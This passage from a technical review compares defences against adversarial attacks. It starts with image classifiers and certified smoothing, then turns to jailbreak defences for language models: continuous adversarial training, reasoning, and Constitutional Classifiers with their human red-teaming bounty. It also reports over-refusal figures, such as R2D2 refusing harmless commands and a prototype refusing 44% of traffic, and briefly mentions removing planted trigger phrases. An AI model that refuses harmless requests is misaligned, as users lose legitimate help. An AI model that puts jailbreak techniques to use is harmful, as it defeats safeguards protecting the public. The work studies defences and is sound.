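| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% | 98.5% / 0% | 25% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% | 91.4% / 0% | 39% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% | 86.2% / 0% | 101% |

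MixedNUTS recovers between a third and a half of the gap in clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. Bai and colleagues emphasise that it increases computation by 25%, but on ImageNet the second classifier doubles the computation. This is still far less than a diffusion purifier with 100 steps requires. MixedNUTS doesn't avoid any of the computation for adversarial training, because it needs a robust classifier that has already been trained.

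These robust accuracies are more reliable than AToP's, because MixedNUTS makes no random choices. MixedNUTS uses only the ordinary classifier's label, which blocks that classifier's gradient, so Bai and colleagues gave the attacker a differentiable stand-in that also bypassed most of the score adjustment. When they kept the adjustment in full, accuracy on CIFAR-100 appeared to be 43.0% instead of 41.8%, and the gradient-free part of AutoAttack fooled the system on 12 images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, the gradient-free attack found no such images, which suggests that the gradients were no longer obscured.

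MixedNUTS probably doesn't protect against more types of attack, because a warp that fools the robust classifier will usually fool the ordinary one too. *Generalist++* averages two networks' weights, so it needs only one forward pass per input, but it requires training both networks.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing can prove, for some images, that no attack within a certain distance will succeed. It replaces a classifier $f$ with

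$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\big(f(x+z)=c\big), \qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

so that $g$ returns the label that $f$ gives most often when random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to the image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an L2 size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the label $g$ returns. Here $p_A$ is the probability of the most common label, $p_B$ is the probability of the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. Since $p_B$ can't exceed $1-p_A$, a simpler and slightly cautious version is $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

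The proof asks how badly a shift of the image could reduce $p_A$. In the worst case, all the noisy images with another label lie beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves straight towards it. If the classifier gives label A with probability $p_A$, that boundary is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ away. After a move of length $r$, the probability of label A is still at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

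which stays above one half until the image reaches the boundary.

If $\sigma = 0.5$, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives the same label on 99% of noisy copies, the radius is about 1.16, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33. No attack within that distance can change the label, regardless of the algorithm used or how much the attacker knows about the defence.

The guarantee depends on the norm used to measure the change. For a CIFAR-10 image, an L2 radius of 1.16 covers every L-infinity change up to about 5.3/255. Changing every value by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of 1.74, which is outside the radius, so the certificate doesn't rule out such an attack, though the attack may still fail. On an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by just 4/255 produces an L2 distance of 6.1, because there are many more values. A small warp or rotation can also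 move an image much further than 1.16.

### Certifying a classifier without retraining it

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so $p_A$ is low and the radius is small or zero. To fix this, Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. The proof applies to any $f$, so it also covers a denoiser and classifier treated as one function.

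Salman and colleagues trained the denoiser to restore the original pixels or to keep the classifier's prediction stable, a goal much like PRN's. They came close to the results of noise-trained classifiers when they had access to the classifier's internals, but not when they could only send it images. They could still certify commercial image-recognition services that outsiders could not retrain.

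Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a downloaded diffusion model. It needs no further training, because removing random noise is what it already does. For each noisy copy, they

1. find the time $t$ at which the diffusion model expects the chosen amount of noise, from $\sigma^2 = (1-\alpha(t))/\alpha(t)$, with $\sigma$ measured on the model's own pixel scale;
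2. add the noise to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$;
3. call the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image;
4. classify that estimate.

DiffPure also adds noise and then denoises, but the label from a single run has no guarantee. The certificate comes from repeating the process and counting how often each label appears.

Calling the denoiser once worked better than the usual gradual denoising, which adds fresh noise at each step. Gradual denoising produced sharper images but sometimes added details from another class. A more advanced deterministic method, which used 35 calls, did better than a single call. At $\sigma = 0.5$ on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%.

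### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a radius of at least the stated size. The table gives it for ImageNet at four L2 radii, with the clean accuracy of the same system in brackets:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images (Cohen and colleagues) | 49.0% (67.0%) | 37.0% (57.0%) | 19.0% (44.0%) | 12.0% (44.0%) |
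| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33.0% (60.0%) | 14.0% (38.0%) | not reported | not reported |
| Best other method in the comparison | 57.0% (68.0%) | 44.6% (57.0%) | 30.4% (49.8%) | 23.4% (49.8%) |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The diffusion denoiser has a large lead at small radii but falls behind at a radius of 3.0. Certifying a large radius requires adding a lot of noise, which leaves too much of the image for the diffusion model to fill in.

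More noise also lowers clean accuracy. The ImageNet classifier scored 88.6% on its own, but 82.8%, 77.1% and 60.0% with noise of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The loss is worse on the smaller CIFAR-10 images, where a classifier with 97.9% accuracy fell to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same noise levels. An operator has to choose the noise level in advance and accept the loss on every image, attacked or not.

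On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 63.0% at a radius of 0.5 and 32.1% at 1.0. Training the classifier further on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 35.5%. It also raised clean accuracy at the lower noise level to 91.2%. Some of the advantage over earlier methods came from using a classifier pretrained on a much larger dataset. A WideResNet trained only on CIFAR-10 had 55.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but further training on denoised images raised this to 63.8%.

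Adversarially trained networks have reached about 81% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same L2 budget of 0.5. Their true robust accuracy may be lower, whereas no future attack can take the certified figure below 65.5%, apart from a small statistical error. The gap of about 16 points is a fair measure of the accuracy given up for a guarantee at this budget.

These certified accuracies date from 2022. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised images and the clean ones a classifier expects, and warns that errors build up when denoising takes many steps. Carlini and colleagues had tested only classification, so *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation of the method to other tasks built on large pretrained vision models.

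### A hundred thousand noisy copies

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so evaluators estimate it from samples. Carlini and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image and 10,000 of each ImageNet image. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 get the same label, evaluators can conclude only that $p_A$ is at least 0.99993, at the usual confidence of 99.9%. The radius can't exceed about $3.8\sigma$, so their results with $\sigma = 0.25$ drop to zero at a radius of 1.0.

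Their system processed 825 copies of CIFAR-10 images a second on a data-centre GPU, so certifying one image took about two minutes and certifying the whole test set took about 14 days of GPU time. For ImageNet, they report 1.5 seconds per image. At that rate, processing 10,000 copies would take just over four hours, but the figure may be for a batch of 32, in which case it would take about eight minutes.

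An operator who only needs a label can use far fewer copies, perhaps ten, and take a majority vote. But the theorem describes a vote over all possible noise, and a small vote can miss the right label when the image is close to the certified limit. In the example with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, an attack of size 1.0 could reduce the probability of the right label to 63%. With ten copies, the right label would then get more than half the votes only about 70% of the time. The prediction procedure that Carlini and colleagues use returns no label unless one is clearly ahead, so an operator has to choose between running more copies and leaving some images unclassified.

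## The same choice in language models

A language model reads a prompt and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train most such models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help making weapons. Attackers write prompts, called jailbreaks, to get the harmful answers anyway. A developer can train the model on jailbreaks until it refuses them, or leave the model unchanged and add a classifier that screens its inputs and outputs.

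Researchers have not agreed on a perturbation budget for text as they have for images. A prompt can have any length, and changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. Text therefore has no standard test equivalent to AutoAttack at 8/255, and a reported attack success rate depends on which attacks the researchers ran and how much harmful detail an answer had to contain to count as a success.

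The add-on also blocks the exchange, whereas an image purifier would repair the input. Blocking is right for a harmful request, but a user whose harmless request is blocked gets no answer. The share of harmless requests refused is therefore the equivalent of lost clean accuracy, for both trained models and add-ons. A model that refused everything would resist every attack, so attack success rates mean little without the refusal rate on harmless requests.

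### Training on vectors instead of words

Adversarial training needs new attacks throughout, and generating them for text takes a lot of computation. PGD can't make small changes to tokens, because they come from a fixed list with no values in between. If the list has 32,000 entries, there are about $10^{90}$ ways to choose 20 tokens, so an attack has to try many candidates and run the model on each. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) names this search as the main limit on the efficiency of training against text attacks.

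Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, avoided the search. A language model first turns each token $v_i$ into a list of numbers $E(v_i)$, called its embedding. They attacked these numbers directly, replacing the prompt with

$$E(v_1)+\delta_1,\;\dots,\;E(v_n)+\delta_n, \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \varepsilon$$

Embeddings can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so PGD works again. The budget $\varepsilon$ ranged from 5% to 30% of the average embedding size, depending on the model.

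Their first method, CAT, minimises the following loss, leaving out the weights on its terms:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta) - \log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\right] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

In the first average, $x$ is a harmful request, $y$ is a refusal, $\hat{y}$ is the start of a harmful answer, and $\delta$ is the change that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely. Training makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The second average covers ordinary conversations, which keep the model from refusing everything. Their other method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations, because its loss discourages large changes from the original model's probabilities.

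The table compares both with R2D2, an earlier method that searches over text. A pass is one run through the model, forwards or backwards:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Attacks during training | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole training run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |

Each attack on the embeddings takes about 128 times less computation. Xhonneux and colleagues report that the whole CAPO run takes 299 times less, partly because it uses fewer attacks.

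Someone who can only type a prompt can't make these small changes to the embeddings. Text attacks are therefore unseen attacks for CAT and CAPO, in the sense that they differ in kind from the ones used in training. Xhonneux and colleagues tested this with three published programs that generate jailbreaks automatically. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests that the model answered:

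| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 97.5% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 65% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 100% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, original | 100% | 75% | 60% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 99% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
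| Zephyr-7B, R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 0% | 60% |

(The paper's results table labels the retrained Zephyr model CAPO, but its text and its list of settings indicate CAT.)

Robustness to changed embeddings clearly carries over to text attacks, though not to all of them. CAT hardly protected Mistral against PAIR and did not protect Phi-3-Mini against it at all. The gains came from the attacks during training, since the same fine-tuning without them left two models about as vulnerable as before. Each result rests on only 40 harmful requests, so a score of 0% could reflect a true rate of up to about 9%.

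R2D2 was robust partly because it refused too much. It refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?", because its harmful training examples were mostly commands. This problem had not shown up in standard knowledge tests, which usually leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a chat. With the formatting restored, R2D2 refused 308 of 5,700 exam questions. The Zephyr model trained with CAT refused 217 and the original model refused none, so CAT's advantage is smaller here than on the 40 harmless requests.

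A single attack step may be enough for training. In a preliminary test on Gemma, a model with two billion parameters, single-step training cut GCG's success rate from 70% to 7.5%, while ten-step CAPO training left it at 17.5%. The test used only one attack, so single-step training could still collapse here as it can on images.

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed at about the same time, changes the values in the model's hidden layers instead of the embeddings. According to Xhonneux and colleagues, these changes are meant to raise the loss on the right answer rather than draw out a particular harmful one. In some cases the method helped remove a model's response to trigger phrases planted in its training data.

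These experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters. A later method, MixAT, combines changes to the embeddings with some text attacks, which would address CAT's weakness of training without real text attacks. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MixAT's training time is close to that of CAT and CAPO.

### How the cost grows with model size

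Adversarial training would become impractical for large models if defending a model took a growing share of the computation used to build it. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, looked for this trend in published data from Howe and colleagues, who had adversarially trained eight sizes of Pythia, a family of language models, to classify text. Canale registered the analysis and the decision rule before looking at the results.

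The main task was to recognise spam. The models had from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs for each size. Canale counted the computation, including the search for attacks, needed to bring the attack's success rate down to 10% of messages or less. The rate also had to stay that low at the next check, and accuracy on unaltered messages had to stay within two points of its starting value.

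All 16 runs reached the target, and the computation needed grew roughly as

$$N^{0.60}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters. The 95% interval for the exponent runs from 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation for its defence. Every Pythia model was first trained on the same amount of text, which takes ten times as much computation for a model ten times as large. The defence's share of that original training fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

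Adversarial training adds only a short stage to the training of these language models, whereas an image classifier takes eight or nine times as much compute to train with it. Much of the difference is because Howe and colleagues started from finished language models and taught them a narrow task.

The exponent was also below 1 on three other tasks, at 0.35, 0.40 and 0.49, though the last was too uncertain to support a conclusion under Canale's rule. But the smallest models had 60 rounds of training and the largest had 5, which may have inflated the cost for small models and made the trend look too favourable. For the four smallest sizes, which all had the same number of rounds, the estimate was 0.25, but its interval, from −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be conclusive.

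The result also covers only one kind of attack, used in both training and testing. When Howe and colleagues trained models on a weaker attack, no model of any size reached the target against the stronger one. Canale makes no claim about chat assistants, and the cost of defending a spam filter is weak evidence about the cost of defending a chat assistant.

### Extra computation for each query

Some models can use more computation by writing out their reasoning before answering. OpenAI researchers found that longer reasoning made a model more resistant to many text attacks but helped much less with altered images. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) later proposed that reasoning helps only if the model can still understand the attacked input. If so, adversarial training would make the extra computation more useful.

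They compared three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training. FARE had an adversarially fine-tuned image encoder, the part that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Delta2 had adversarial training throughout. The test used 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool a different set of models, with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. Each cell gives accuracy without and then with written reasoning:

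| Model | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, no adversarial training | 69.5% → 82.0% | 38.0% → 44.5% |
| FARE | 61.5% → 71.0% | 56.0% → 65.5% |
| Delta2 | 62.0% → 72.5% | 62.0% → 73.0% |

On attacked images, only the gains for FARE and Delta2 met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis, but reasoning multiplied accuracy on these images by 1.17 or 1.18 for all three models, and the robust models gained more points because they started higher. Two much larger models without adversarial training did badly with or without reasoning, which raised accuracy from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B.

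A second experiment gives better support. The attacker had full access to the weights and used PGD to make the model name a wrong shape, colour or texture. The prompt included an instruction to trust a correct text description over the image, and McDonald and colleagues added computation by repeating the description up to five times. With a very large budget of 64/255, the attack on ordinary LLaVA needed 6.2 steps on average without the instruction and 7.4 with five repetitions. The average rose from 6.7 to 9.2 for FARE and from 25.4 to 63.2 for Delta2. Delta2 gained far more, even in relative terms, but these figures measure the attacker's effort, not whether the attack eventually works.

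McDonald and colleagues also fine-tuned the image encoder of InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length. Reasoning over thousands of tokens substantially improved the model's accuracy on attacked images only after this fine-tuning. But greater initial robustness didn't always mean a larger gain, because some settings that gave higher initial accuracy left less room for reasoning to improve it.

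Adversarial training still lowered accuracy on unaltered images. With reasoning, FARE and Delta2 scored about ten points below ordinary LLaVA. McDonald and colleagues therefore recommend adversarial training mainly for systems where security matters most.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed tests of an add-on for language models. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how its researchers built one to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

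1. Write a "constitution", a list in plain language of forbidden and permitted kinds of content.
2. Have a language model without safety training write requests and replies of both kinds.
3. Add translations, paraphrases, known and automatically generated jailbreaks, and a large pool of harmless text.
4. Train one classifier to judge prompts and another to judge replies.

After every token, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete reply is to be harmful, and it stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold. Users can therefore read a reply as the model writes it. Changing what the system blocks requires a new constitution and new classifiers, but no change to the guarded model.

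Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission after learning which answers had succeeded. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

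The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a smaller system for chemical weapons only. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and increased the computation for each query by 23.7%. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to under 5%, including on types of jailbreak left out of its training. The people who attacked the prototype never tested this version, so no system in the study had both a low refusal rate and thousands of hours of human testing.

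Sharma and colleagues also compared training with screening on a sample of prompts from the human testers. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model without safety training and 14% for one trained to refuse. The trained model's rate fell to 2% with the input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. This suggests that screening can block many more attacks than ordinary safety training, but the trained model had not had adversarial training such as CAT. The testers had also written their prompts to get past the classifiers, often changing the question so much that even the unguarded model rarely gave a harmful answer.

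### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a newer version that uses much less computation. Its first stage is a linear probe, which reads the numbers that the guarded model has already computed while writing its reply. At token $t$, it estimates the probability of harm as

$$\sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ contains the values from the model's layers, $W$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Even a small separate language model with four billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

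The probe has to score each token, but its training labels cover whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless question, and the probe should not learn to flag such openings. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average its scores over 16 tokens during training and give more weight to the parts it scores as most harmful.

When the score is high enough, a separate classifier reads both the prompt and the reply so far, and the system combines the two scores. Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. The table compares the final system with the earlier ones. Computation is relative to the old pair of classifiers, and a serious jailbreak is one that answers more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

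| System | Relative computation | Serious jailbreaks found | Test queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the old add-on's computation, not of the guarded model's. If the old add-on increased the computation for each query by about 24%, as the 2025 system did, the final one would increase it by less than 1%. An image purifier can use up the computation it saves on training within hours of heavy traffic, but a probe that adds this little would take far longer.

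The evidence for better protection is weaker. If the final system were as vulnerable as the old pair, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding no more than one serious jailbreak in 198,000 queries. The test questions and rewards had also changed, and the systems guarded different Claude models.

In a month of real traffic, Cunningham and colleagues' system refused one query in 2,000, or 0.05%. They compare this with 0.38% for the 2025 system, but their own version of the old pair refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. Some of the refused queries may have been harmful, which would make the rate for harmless ones even lower. But most people never ask about dangerous chemistry or biology, so an average over all traffic is a poor guide to the refusal rate for those who do for good reasons. Sharma and colleagues saw a larger increase in refusals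 for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Nobody in the reward programme found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Both kinds of defence have also proved weaker under adaptive testing.

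Anthropic can keep its classifiers in place because it runs Claude on its own servers. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without add-on classifiers, so developers who release such models have to rely mainly on training, although users can also retrain the model.
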